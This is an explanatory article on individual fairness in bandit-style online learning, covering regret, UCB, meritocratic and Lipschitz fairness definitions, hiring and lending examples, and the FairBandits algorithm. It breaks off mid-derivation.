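# Individual fairness in online learning and bandits

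## Background: learning by deciding, and treating like cases alike

Individual fairness in online learning limits how a decision maker may treat one person relative to another while it is still learning from its own decisions. The usual examples are banks, employers and web platforms that let an algorithm choose among people, observe the results, and adjust. The subject draws on the theory of bandit problems, in which a decision maker chooses repeatedly and sees only the results of the options it chose. It also draws on a definition of fairness under which similar people should receive similar treatment. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) brought the two together.

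### The lender's problem

Suppose that three people apply to a lender each morning, one from each of three populations, and that the lender has money for one loan. The lender picks an applicant and finds out whether that person repays. Real loans run for years, but the model assumes the lender learns the outcome before the next morning. Each morning is a *round*, numbered $t = 1, 2, \dots, T$. Each applicant is an *arm*, a term taken from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. In round $t$, the applicant from population $j$ has a *context* $x_j^t$, the contents of the loan application. The *reward* is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise, so an applicant's expected reward is the probability of repayment.

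That probability is a function $f_j$ of the context, which the lender does not know. This model, from Joseph and colleagues, gives each population its own function because the same evidence can be more predictive in one population than in another. In college admissions, for example, a high score on the SAT, an American entrance test, may predict less in a wealthy population that hires tutors than in a working-class one that does not.

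The lender's *history* at round $t$ is the record of all contexts, choices and rewards so far. The lender uses the history and the morning's applications to compute a *selection probability* $\pi_j^t$ for each arm, then draws an arm at random according to those probabilities. For example, if the probabilities are one half, one half and zero, the lender tosses a coin between the first two applicants and turns the third away. Most fairness rules in this field constrain the selection probability, not the result of the draw.

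Contexts make this a contextual bandit problem. Without them, it is the classic bandit problem, in which each arm has a fixed average reward. The classic problem still applies when a loan officer has already sorted applicants into a few classes and cannot tell the members of a class apart.

In both versions the lender never learns what the people it refused would have done. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this gap *selective labels* and points to the same gap in hiring, where a firm sees the job performance only of those it hired. The gap also affects later decisions, because lenders often build new credit-scoring rules from the truncated records produced under the old ones, as *Profitable Bandits* (2018) notes. It also appears when applicants come one at a time and the bank accepts or rejects each one. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank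 Loan Problem* (2021) treats this as a two-armed bandit problem in which rejection has a known payoff of zero and gives the bank no new information.

### Why the lender must explore

An algorithm that always chooses arm 1 cannot learn whether arm 2 is better, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) points out. An algorithm therefore has to *explore*, which means choosing an arm partly for the information it will provide. To *exploit*, by contrast, is to choose the arm that looks best on present evidence.

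A lender that only exploits can get stuck lending to the worse class of applicants. Suppose members of two classes repay with probability 0.9 and 0.6. The lender makes one loan in each class, then always lends to the class with the higher observed repayment rate. With probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, the borrower from the better class defaults and the other repays, so the observed rates are 0 and 1. The weaker class's rate will always stay above 0 because it includes that first repayment. The lender therefore never returns to the better class and loses 0.3 expected repayments in every later round.

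### Regret

*Regret* puts a figure on such losses. It is the expected reward that the learner gives up, over all rounds, compared with a stated benchmark. The usual benchmark is a policy that knows the functions $f_j$ and picks the best applicant every time:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \max_j f_j(x_j^t) - \sum_j \pi_j^t f_j(x_j^t) \Big].$$

Here are three rounds in which the lender begins by choosing at random, then backs the second-best applicant, then finds the best one.

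| Round | True repayment probabilities | Selection probabilities | Best possible | Lender's expected reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.7 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The regret after three rounds is 0.3. Luck in the repayments does not affect this figure. If the borrower in round 2 repays in full, the loss for that round is still 0.1, because a better choice was available.

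### Confidence intervals and UCB

To explore sensibly the lender needs to know how far to trust its averages. Return to the classic case, with classes of applicants and no contexts, and say that the lender has made $n$ loans to a class. A standard inequality on averages of independent outcomes (Hoeffding's) yields the *confidence radius*

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}.$$

The *confidence interval*, from the observed average minus $r$ to the observed average plus $r$, contains the true repayment rate with probability at least $1 - 2/T^4$. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the interval's width takes four times as many loans.

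UCB, short for upper confidence bound, always chooses the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. That end can be high because the arm's average is good or because the lender has little data on it, and UCB does not distinguish between the two. Suppose $T$ is 10,000, and the lender has made 1,600 loans to class A, of which 80 per cent were repaid, and 400 loans to class B, of which 70 per cent were repaid. The radii are about 0.107 and 0.215, so A's interval reaches 0.907 and B's reaches 0.915. UCB therefore lends to B, although B has the worse record.

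To prove that this works, suppose every interval contains the true rate, which is very likely, and UCB has just chosen class $a$ although it is worse than the best class by a gap $\Delta$. The top of $a$'s interval is at most $2r$ above $a$'s true rate, where $r$ is the interval's radius. The top of the best class's interval is at least the best true rate. Since $a$'s interval reached higher, $\Delta$ is at most $2r$, and substituting the formula for $r$ gives $n \le 8 \ln T / \Delta^2$. UCB therefore stops choosing a worse class after a limited number of trials. With a gap of 0.3 and 10,000 rounds, the limit is about 819 loans. On those loans, UCB loses about 246 expected repayments, compared with roughly 3,000 for the stuck lender.

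In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved a bound of this kind for UCB1, the standard version of the algorithm. The bound holds after any number of rounds, whereas earlier results guaranteed logarithmic regret only in the long run.

With contexts, the lender puts the interval around its prediction for a particular applicant, and the interval is wide for people unlike those it has lent to before. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tests this approach on records of applicants for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. It compares the firm's recruiters with two algorithms that decide whom to interview. One picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired, and the other uses UCB. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4 per cent of the recruiters' choices, 4.2 per cent of the first algorithm's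 and 24.3 per cent of UCB's, although UCB had no diversity target. An estimated 27 per cent of the people UCB selected would have been hired, against 32 per cent for the purely predictive algorithm and 10 per cent for the recruiters. These yields are estimates because the firm's records show outcomes only for people it interviewed, just as the lender sees repayment only from people it lends to.

Exploration can therefore give opportunities to people who are underrepresented in past data, but it does so by treating applicants unequally. If two applicants have the same predicted prospects, UCB selects the one there is less data about, and the other loses out for a reason unrelated to merit.

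### What it means for regret to grow slowly

Results in this field usually describe how regret grows with the number of rounds $T$ and ignore constant factors. If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average loss per round never shrinks. This happens to the stuck lender, and also to a lender that reserves a fixed share of its loans, say a tenth, for applicants picked at random. The second lender learns who is best, but its random loans keep adding regret at the same rate. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the total still rises, but the loss per round shrinks toward zero. When $T$ goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, $\sqrt{T}$ goes from 100 to 1,000, so regret per round falls to a tenth of what it was. Over the same range, $\ln T$ rises only from 9.2 to 13.8.

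UCB has one regret bound that is logarithmic in the number of rounds $T$ and another of order $\sqrt{kT \ln T}$, where $k$ is the number of arms. The two are consistent because the first depends on the gap $\Delta$ between arms, while the second holds for every gap. The logarithmic bound carries a factor of $1/\Delta$, so it becomes useless when two arms are nearly equal. At a gap of 0.01, the bound for 10,000 rounds is over 7,000, yet a lender that chose the wrong arm every time would lose only 100. The worst gaps are intermediate ones, large enough for mistakes to matter but too small to detect quickly. The second bound is nearly the best possible, since Slivkins shows that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{kT}$ on some problem. In contextual problems with linear rewards, the best achievable rate is also $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors. These rates provide a baseline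 for measuring how much regret a fairness rule adds.

### Similar people, similar chances

Nothing so far protects an applicant from the lender's arithmetic. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which later papers cite by its 2012 publication date, proposed a protection that attaches to each pair of people: any two who are similar with respect to the task at hand should receive similar treatment. The idea is an old one, and *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links it to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency. What was new was the formula. A *similarity metric* $d(x, y)$ gives the distance between two people for the task, and a decision rule $M$ assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The rule is fair if, for every pair,

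$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, hence *Lipschitz fairness*. For a plain choice between lending and not lending, the most common $D$ reduces to the difference between the two people's chances. If two applicants are at distance 0.05 and one has a 60 per cent chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 55 and 65 per cent. Some versions multiply the distance by a constant, which tightens or loosens the rule.

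The definition works well only if decisions can be random. A lender that approves or rejects with certainty can set the probability of approval only to 0 or 1, so it must give the same answer to any two people less than a full unit apart. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, without the rule, a lender that maximizes only reward may approve one applicant and reject another with a nearly identical financial profile because a decision boundary runs between them. Under Lipschitz fairness, the probability of approval must rise gradually across the boundary. Two similar people may still get different answers, but their chances of approval must be similar.

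*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) applies the condition to the applicants within one round of a bandit problem, so that $|\pi_i^t - \pi_j^t| \le d(x_i^t, x_j^t)$. Suppose that the three applicants in round 1 of the table above, with repayment probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, are all at distance 0.1 from one another. The lender can then select the best applicant with probability at most 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for each of the others. Its expected reward drops from 0.9 to 0.72, even if it knows every repayment probability exactly. When fairness and reward conflict in this way, measuring regret against the unconstrained optimum would penalize the learner for obeying the constraint. Researchers therefore often use the *best fair policy* as the benchmark, meaning the one with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint.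 Against that benchmark, the lender's random choice in round 1 has a regret of 0.02 instead of 0.2.

### Who supplies the metric

This definition depends on the metric $d$. Dwork and colleagues wanted $d$ to express the truth about who is similar or, failing that, the best approximation society could agree on. They imagined that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it would be public and open to revision. They conceded that justifying access to such a metric was "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework, but replied that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores. This example is weaker than it looks because, as they partly admit in a footnote, a credit score ranks people by quality rather than measuring how alike they are.

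The difficulty arises even in ordinary cases. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers a firm with one applicant who has a bachelor's degree and a year of relevant experience, and another who has a master's degree and the same experience. Someone has to put a number on how different these two are and decide whether a third applicant is closer to one or the other, which most employers have never thought about. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) still call specifying these distances the bottleneck that has kept individual fairness from wide use. Their method asks experts only whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third, and estimates the distances from many such answers, some of which may be wrong. This asks less of the experts, but it still assumes there are experts whose judgements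 of similarity should be the standard.

Joseph and colleagues used expected reward instead of an outside metric, requiring that a less qualified applicant never have a better chance of being chosen than a more qualified one. Gillen and colleagues kept the metric but assumed that people can only recognise violations of it, not write it down.

Much of the wider literature instead uses *group fairness*, which requires a statistic such as the selection rate to be comparable across groups defined by a protected attribute like race or sex. A lender can meet this requirement and still treat individuals badly, for instance by deliberately choosing the members of a group who are less likely to repay.

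The 2012 framework takes its metric and loss function as given, but the lender has no records on its first day. By the hundredth day, it may know one population well and another hardly at all, so two equally good applicants may face different odds only because of whom it lent to before. It cannot wait until it knows more, because it learns by lending, and good decisions in round 10,000 do not help the person it turned away in round 10. This raises the question of what a learner owes people while it is still ignorant.

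## The 2016 definition, and how ordinary exploration breaks it

Joseph and colleagues proposed an answer in 2016: from the very first round, a learner must never prefer a worse applicant to a better one. Later papers call this *meritocratic fairness*. The formal version has a parameter δ, a small probability of failure that the designer sets in advance. An algorithm is *δ-fair* if, for every sequence of contexts and every set of reward distributions, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the history $h$: in all rounds $t$, and for all pairs of arms $j$ and $j'$,

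$$\pi^t_{j|h} > \pi^t_{j'|h} \quad \text{only if} \quad f_j(x^t_j) > f_{j'}(x^t_{j'}).$$

The left side compares the two applicants' chances of selection, and the right side compares their expected rewards.

### The rule, clause by clause

The right side contains the true function $f_j$, not the lender's estimate of it. A lender that gives one applicant better odds because of a better record therefore breaks the rule if the record was misleading, even if the decision seemed sensible at the time.

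The definition applies only to comparisons between people in the same round. If a strong applicant loses to a stronger one on Monday, and a weak applicant gets a loan on Tuesday because nobody better applied, the lender has not violated it. The lender may also toss a coin to choose between two equally good applicants.

"All rounds" includes round 1, when the lender has no repayment data and any preference would be a guess. The only safe policy at that point is to give everyone the same chance.

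The parameter δ limits the probability that a run contains any unfair round, not the share of rounds that may be unfair. Suppose δ is 0.05 and the lender operates for 10,000 rounds. If all 10,000 rounds were rerun many times, with repayments drawn afresh each time, at least 95 per cent of the runs would have to contain no unfair round. The definition sets no limit on how badly the lender behaves in the remaining runs.

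A guarantee that covers every round at once requires wider confidence intervals. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, the lender computes 30,000 intervals, and the simplest way to keep the total chance of failure at 0.05 is to let each interval fail with probability 0.05/30,000. For a given number of loans, Hoeffding's inequality then makes each interval about twice as wide as an ordinary 95 per cent interval. This increase is modest for so strict a guarantee because the width grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

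The opening words, "for every sequence of contexts and every set of reward distributions", matter most because they rule out an algorithm that is fair only for typical applicants, or only when its best guess about the reward distributions is correct.

The table shows six ways of dividing the chances among three applicants whose true probabilities of repayment are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4. For each, it shows whether the division satisfies the 2016 rule and a weaker rule, which only requires the lender to give the same chance to people of equal merit.

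| Selection probabilities | Expected reward | 2016 rule | Rule for equals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.64 | Fair | Fair |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.70 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.2 | 0.64 | Unfair | Unfair |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | Unfair | Unfair |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.58 | Unfair | Fair |

A lottery among all three is fair, even though it gives the weakest applicant the same chance as the others, because the rule forbids favouring a worse applicant but doesn't require favouring a better one. Choosing the first applicant with certainty earns as much as any policy can, but it is unfair because the second applicant is just as good and has no chance of being chosen. The lender could earn the same 0.70 fairly by tossing a coin between those two.

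### Merit in place of a metric

Joseph and colleagues use expected reward as the similarity metric, so two applicants count as alike if they are equally likely to repay, even if they differ in other ways.

However, the lender does not know this metric and must learn it by lending. Lipschitz fairness can reduce reward even when the lender knows exactly who is best. The 2016 rule, by contrast, never stops a lender from choosing an applicant it correctly believes to be the best, so any reward lost under the rule is due to the lender's ignorance.

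The distance between two applicants is symmetric, so it can't show which of them has more merit. The weaker rule in the table is a case of Lipschitz fairness. If the distance is 0 when two applicants have equal expected rewards and 1 when they differ, the condition constrains only the treatment of applicants with equal expected rewards. Joseph and colleagues mention this version but prefer their own as a protection for individuals. The last row of the table shows why, since the weaker rule would even let the lender give the loan to the worst applicant with certainty. All their results, including the proofs that fair learning must be slow, also hold for the weaker rule, so requiring equal treatment of equals is enough to slow learning.

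The 2016 rule ignores how large a difference in merit is, so in this respect it protects people less than Lipschitz fairness does. Once the lender is sure that one applicant repays with probability 0.701 and another with probability 0.700, it may always lend to the first and never to the second. A Lipschitz condition with expected reward as the metric would keep their chances of a loan almost equal.

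The rule also does not constrain the total number of loans each population receives. If members of one population repay less often on average, the lender may end up making fewer loans to that population. But on any morning when that population's applicant is at least as creditworthy as the others, the lender must not favour the others.

### Why learning is harder to make fair than choosing

A lender that knew every $f_j$ could satisfy the rule by picking the best applicant each morning and drawing lots if several tied for best. This policy is fair and has zero regret, so a lender with this knowledge that pursues repayments has every reason to be fair. Joseph and colleagues describe their main conceptual result as showing that this is no longer true once the lender has to learn.

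In the UCB example, the lender's confidence intervals run from 0.693 to 0.907 for class A, which has the better record, and from 0.485 to 0.915 for class B. UCB picks B with certainty because B's upper bound is higher.

Suppose first that the true rates match the records, 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. Then UCB has given the worse applicant, B, a probability of 1 and the better one, A, a probability of 0, which clearly violates the rule.

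Suppose instead that the true rates are 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B, which the records also allow because both lie inside the intervals. Then UCB chose correctly, and a cautious lender that preferred A for its better record would have been unfair. The lender cannot tell which case it is in, so a δ-fair algorithm must be fair in both, and it can do this only by giving A and B equal chances. If the true rates are 0.8 and 0.7, tossing a coin loses 0.05 expected repayments per round compared with lending to A, and this loss continues until the intervals separate. With more than two arms, overlaps can connect applicants in a chain, and the algorithm must then give everyone in the chain an equal chance.

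Exploitation, like exploration, can therefore break the rule. The stuck lender never explored, yet it was unfair to the better class in every round after the one unlucky default.

Regret is a poor measure of how often this happens. UCB puts all its probability on one arm, so every loan to a worse class is a violation. With a gap of 0.3 between two classes and 10,000 rounds, the earlier bound allows up to about 819 such loans. If the gap is zero, UCB has no regret, yet it violates the 2016 rule in practically every round because it picks one of two equal applicants with certainty. A lottery in every round never violates the rule, but its regret grows in proportion to $T$ whenever the arms differ.

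### Rawls, and the version without groups

*Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2017) kept the 2016 model, with one applicant from each population in every round, and connected the rule to the political philosopher John Rawls. Under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have "the same prospects of success" wherever they started in society. The paper also cites *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about employment tests. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote there that the law allows tests that measure a person's fitness for the job and does not require employers to prefer the less qualified because of minority origins.

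This paper's formula matches Rawls's principle only loosely. His principle concerns people who are equal, but the formula requires only that a strictly better applicant have at least as good a chance as a worse one. Read literally, it would allow the row "1, 0, 0" in the table. In practice this matters little, because a lender can seldom rule out that either of two similar applicants is slightly better, and must then treat them equally.

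A deeper difference is that Rawls counted talent and effort as merit, while the 2016 rule counts expected reward at the time of the decision. Someone who is as gifted and determined as a rival but went to worse schools may have a lower expected reward, in which case the rule lets the employer reject them. The rule is closer to careers open to talents, an ideal that Rawls contrasted with fair equality of opportunity. Under this thinner ideal, positions go to whoever is best qualified at the time.

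A later version of the paper drops the groups and treats the applicants in each round as individuals, each described by a list of features and scored by the same unknown function. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite Contextual Bandits*, a short companion paper by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, states the resulting guarantee that anyone who is currently more qualified than another person will always have at least as good a chance of selection. The paper calls this *weakly meritocratic* fairness. It is "meritocratic" because quality is the standard, and "weakly" so because the learner may treat a better and a worse option equally, as long as it never favours the worse one.

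Both papers also defend the demand for fairness in every round. Forgiving a learner a few early mistakes, say in 1 per cent of rounds, could leave a rare kind of applicant with no protection. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner could be unfair in 100, and those might be all the rounds in which that kind of applicant appears. Joseph and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that always prefers less qualified white male lawyers to more qualified female scientists. If that comparison arises rarely enough, the algorithm would stay within a limit on the share of unfair rounds. They add that large systems keep learning for as long as they are in use, so a grace period for training might never end.

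This is a good argument against allowing some unfair rounds without restricting whom they affect. It is a weaker argument against limiting unfair rounds separately for each kind of applicant, though someone would then have to list the kinds, and individual fairness is attractive partly because it avoids such lists. Joseph and colleagues claim only that they see no clear way to relax the rule without exposing some correspondingly small population to unfair treatment.

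### Who loses when a learner explores

The later version of the Rawlsian paper includes simulations to test how often UCB breaks the rule. In each round ten applicants arrive, each described by two numbers drawn at random between −1 and 1. An applicant's true quality is a weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights unknown to the learner. The rewards are noisy, with a random error about twice as large as the typical spread in quality among applicants. The learner may select any number of applicants, and this variant of UCB selects everyone whose confidence interval reaches above zero.

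Joseph and colleagues counted a person as mistreated if the algorithm passed them over and selected someone of lower quality in the same round. Over 100 runs of 10,000 rounds each, UCB mistreated an average of nearly 400 of the 100,000 applicants per run, which is about 0.4 per cent, or one person every 25 rounds. Each case violates the 2016 rule, and a δ-fair algorithm would have to avoid all of them in most runs. A designer who looked only at regret would probably still call this a success. The setting is easy, with two features and a truly linear reward, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a real lender would mistreat people.

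A further simulation compared how often UCB mistreats members of a majority and a minority population. Each applicant has two features, which always have the same value in the majority, who make up 80 to 95 per cent of applicants, and vary independently in the minority. Only the first feature affects quality, but this information is not built into the learner. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 25 rounds each, UCB was substantially more likely to mistreat members of the majority.

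The learner can tell from majority applicants how quality changes when both features rise together, but not which feature is responsible. For example, a majority applicant with features (0.5, 0.5) and a minority applicant with features (0.5, −0.5) both have a true quality of 0.5. If the learner's data come from a pool that is 90 per cent majority, the minority applicant's confidence interval is more than four times as wide as the majority applicant's. UCB ranks applicants by the upper end of the interval, so it favours the minority applicant.

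The Rawlsian version of the paper reports a related test, in which the learner chooses one of two applicants per round and sometimes picks the worse one. The population was 90 per cent majority and 10 per cent minority, with the same kinds of groups as above. A member of the majority was nearly seven times as likely as a member of the minority to be the better applicant who was passed over. The test covered a million runs of 25 rounds each, so chance does not explain the result, but the setting was designed to bring the effect out.

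Joseph and colleagues warn against taking comfort in the fact that the majority bears the burden, because the majority in a data set can be the group that has suffered discrimination, as may happen in criminal sentencing records. An unusual profile protects a person from UCB's exploration, but people with unusual profiles are not necessarily disadvantaged.

The résumé-screening study by Li and colleagues shows a similar mechanism at work on real applicants. Their UCB algorithm scores applicant $i$ as

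$$\text{predicted chance of being hired} + 1.96 \times B_i,$$

where $B_i$ is an *exploration bonus*. The bonus is larger the further the applicant's record lies from the average, and it gives extra weight to traits that vary little in the training data. Race and ethnicity enter the calculation along with education and work history. Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, which helps to explain why UCB selected so many more of them than the firm's recruiters did.

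Asian applicants received smaller exploration bonuses from UCB because they were a large group, making up 58 per cent of the pool. They received 57 per cent of interviews when recruiters chose and 43 per cent when UCB chose. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, it could no longer base bonuses on those traits. The Asian share of interviews rose to 63 per cent, and the Black and Hispanic share fell from 24 to 14 per cent.

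The study reports the make-up of the people selected and an estimate of how many of them the firm would have hired, so the 43 per cent does not show that the majority was mistreated, as it was in the simulations. Finding a violation of the 2016 rule requires knowing that a particular rejected applicant was truly better than someone the algorithm selected in the same round. Joseph and colleagues could check this because they had set every applicant's quality themselves. The firm's records have no outcome for the 95 per cent of applicants whom recruiters rejected before the interview. There are hints that such a check would find some violations. Asian applicants tended to have relatively high hiring rates, and Li and colleagues suggest that exploration may have led UCB to pick weaker candidates, particularly early on, which would explain why its yield was below that of the purely predictive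 algorithm.

Anyone who wanted to enforce the 2016 rule would face the same difficulty. An outsider can seldom prove that a single decision broke the rule, because the proof depends on a true expected reward that nobody observes. They would have to rely on a mathematical argument that the algorithm follows the rule.

The study also complicates the case against exploration. The purely predictive algorithm, which gave no bonuses, selected a smaller share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. If it did so because it had too little data to recognise the good applicants among them, it was unfair to those applicants under the same rule. Li and colleagues expect the bonuses to shrink as the algorithm learns, so any lasting gain in diversity would have to come from discovering that Black and Hispanic applicants were better than earlier data suggested. That discovery requires some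 form of exploration, which the 2016 rule permits as long as the learner chooses by lottery among people it cannot yet rank.

### When measured merit carries past injustice

Everything so far assumes that the reward accurately measures a person's merit. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) examine what happens when it does not. They distinguish the *construct space*, which contains the qualities a decision maker cares about, from the *observed space*, which contains what anyone can measure. For example, an employer who wants to know how well an applicant understands the job might look at years of experience, and a college that wants intelligent students might look at test scores. The requirement that similar people receive similar decisions refers to similarity in the construct space, but an algorithm has access only to the measurements.

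Friedler and colleagues prove that this does little harm if the measurements are nearly faithful, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get". Suppose that measuring people changes the distance between any two of them by at most 0.01, and that the decision rule changes it by at most another 0.02. Then two people at a true distance of 0.05 receive decisions no more than 0.08 apart.

The guarantee fails under what they call *structural bias*, where the measurements distort distances between groups more than distances within them. They cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of ability. If the distortion gives two equally able people different measurements, an algorithm that follows those measurements will treat them differently. No algorithm can guarantee to correct this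 from the measurements alone, because they don't show which differences are real.

Friedler and colleagues see the 2016 rule as a partial exception. Because each population has its own function $f_j$, the learner can correct for test scores that are distorted in this way. They describe the rule as a bridge between the two views of the data. The later version without groups scores everyone with a single function, so it can make the same correction only if the features record which population a person belongs to.

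Separate functions can correct for misleading features but not for misleading rewards, because the learner estimates each $f_j$ from rewards. Suppose an employer uses supervisors' ratings as the reward, and the supervisors mark members of one population down by 0.1. Two applicants who would do the job equally well could then have recorded expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.6. More data will not remove the gap, because the confidence intervals narrow around those two values. Once the intervals separate, the employer may choose the first applicant every time and still satisfy the rule. Deliberate tampering with the rewards could have the same effect.

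Part of the disagreement is about which merit to measure. Friedler and colleagues draw on the economist John Roemer, who asks at what point in a person's life society should level the playing field. One college may want to reward what applicants have achieved by the time they apply, while another may look for the potential they were born with, regardless of how schooling affected it. These are different reward functions, and applicants may rank differently under each. The 2016 rule applies to whichever function the designer supplies.

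Joseph and colleagues concede most of this. They write that their definition does not promise to correct past inequities or biased data, and that it assumes an accurate mapping from features to true quality. They add that Friedler and colleagues have shown how hard fairness is without such a mapping. They offer the rule as a minimum condition for a fair process, one that may not be enough by itself.

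The two parts of this reply are connected, because the rule is a minimum only if the measure is accurate. Suppose the second applicant in the example is truly better, at 0.75 against 0.70, but the biased ratings put the second at 0.65. Fairness in the construct space now forbids favouring the first applicant, while the rule, applied to the ratings, forbids favouring the second. An employer that followed the ratings would violate fairness in the construct space while believing it was meeting that condition. The rule still offers a narrower protection, since it stops the learner from treating anyone worse because it lacks data about them. This protection is worth having when the reward is a plain fact, such as repayment, but is worth less when the reward is somebody's opinion.

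Hiring data are often of the second sort. Li and colleagues had to define a good applicant as one the firm would hire after an interview, and they acknowledge that the managers making those decisions may be biased. The firm's interviewers grade candidates on technical skill, communication and "cultural fit" before voting on an offer. Ratings of actual job performance existed for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data.

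## Chained confidence intervals and the cubic cost of fairness

When the confidence intervals of two classes of applicants overlap, a fair lender has to give both the same chance. With more than two classes, the lender must follow this rule for every pair at once, and the same class can belong to several pairs. Joseph and colleagues wrote an algorithm for this situation, FairBandits, which works in the classic bandit problem, where each arm is a class of applicants.

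### How FairBandits chooses

Two arms are *linked* if their confidence intervals overlap, and *chained* if a sequence of links connects them. FairBandits keeps an interval for each of the $k$ classes and a list of *active* classes. At the start every class is active and every interval runs from 0 to 1. In each round, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It finds the active class whose interval has the highest upper end.
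2. It keeps every active class that is chained to that one and strikes the others off the list for good.
3. It draws one of the remaining classes at random, with equal probabilities, and lends to its applicant.
4. It updates the average and the interval of the class it lent to, and leaves the other intervals as they were.

UCB would lend to the class found in step 1. FairBandits uses that class only to decide who takes part in the lottery.

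After $n$ loans to a class, its interval at round $t$ extends on either side of the observed average by

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big((\pi (t+1))^2 / 3\delta\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14 and not a selection probability.

Suppose three classes have the intervals A [0.60, 0.80], B [0.45, 0.65] and C [0.30, 0.50]. All of A's interval lies above C's, so the lender can be confident that A is better than C. It must still give each class a chance of one third. A and B overlap between 0.60 and 0.65, so either may be better and their chances must be equal. B and C overlap between 0.45 and 0.50, so their chances must be equal too, which makes A's chance equal to C's.

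The lender can't be sure it is being fair if it leaves anyone out. If it drops C and tosses a coin between A and B, it favours B over C, which is unfair if the true rates are 0.46 for B and 0.48 for C. If it drops both B and C, it favours A over B, which is unfair if the true rates are 0.61 for A and 0.63 for B. The record is compatible with either pair of rates.

With δ at 0.05, intervals of this width take about 1,010 loans per class. Narrowing them from 0.20 to 0.14 takes about 2,220 loans per class in total. The assumed averages in the table have moved slightly by then, to 0.71, 0.54 and 0.41.

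| Round | A | B | C | Chances of a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| about 3,030 | [0.60, 0.80] | [0.45, 0.65] | [0.30, 0.50] | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| about 6,670 | [0.64, 0.78] | [0.47, 0.61] | [0.34, 0.48] | 1, 0, 0 |

In the last row, A's interval no longer overlaps B's. The chain with the highest upper end now contains only A, so B and C leave the list together and A gets every later loan. The intervals of B and C still overlap, and the lender will never learn which of them is better, but it doesn't need to because neither can now be chosen. If the true rates are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, the lottery reduced expected repayments by about 0.15 per round, or about 1,000 in total.

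Kontalexi (2024), in *Fairness Constraints and Reward Manipulation in Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes FairBandits as a version of *successive elimination*, a standard algorithm, with a different rule for removing arms. Successive elimination also plays all active arms equally often, but it drops an arm as soon as its interval lies wholly below that of any one other arm. With intervals calculated as above, it would have dropped C after about 410 loans per class. FairBandits kept C in the lottery for about 1,800 more because B's interval still overlapped both A's and C's.

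### Why the lottery is fair

The fairness proof first shows that the confidence intervals are probably all correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, an interval updated at round $t$ misses the true rate with probability at most $6\delta/(\pi t)^2$. Over all rounds these probabilities sum to at most $\delta$, because $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every interval contains the true rate in every round. When this holds, only a class $i$ in the lottery and a class $j$ that has dropped out need checking, because two classes in the lottery have equal chances and two that have left it have none. When $j$ dropped out, its interval overlapped with none of those in the surviving chain. The chain's intervals covered an unbroken stretch that included the highest upper end, so $j$'s interval lay below all of them. Class $i$ was in that chain, so its true rate is higher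 than $j$'s, and the 2016 rule allows the lender to prefer it.

The best class never drops out of such a run, because its interval overlaps the interval with the highest upper end. The upper end of the best class's interval is at least its own true rate, which is at least the true rate of the class with the highest upper end.

Permanent removal is safe here because a class's repayment rate never changes. In the contextual setting, applicants from the same population can vary in strength over time, so fair algorithms for linear rewards rebuild the chains every round.

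### What the lottery costs

The regret bound follows from how quickly the intervals shrink and how far a chain can stretch. A class that is still active at round $t$ has been in every lottery so far, with a chance of at least $1/k$ each time, so it has received about $t/k$ loans. Bad luck can leave it short by roughly $\sqrt{t}$, which stops mattering once $t$ is well above $k^2$. Write $L$ for the logarithm in the formula for $r$. It grows so slowly that it hardly affects the argument. With $n = t/k$, the width of an active class's interval is about

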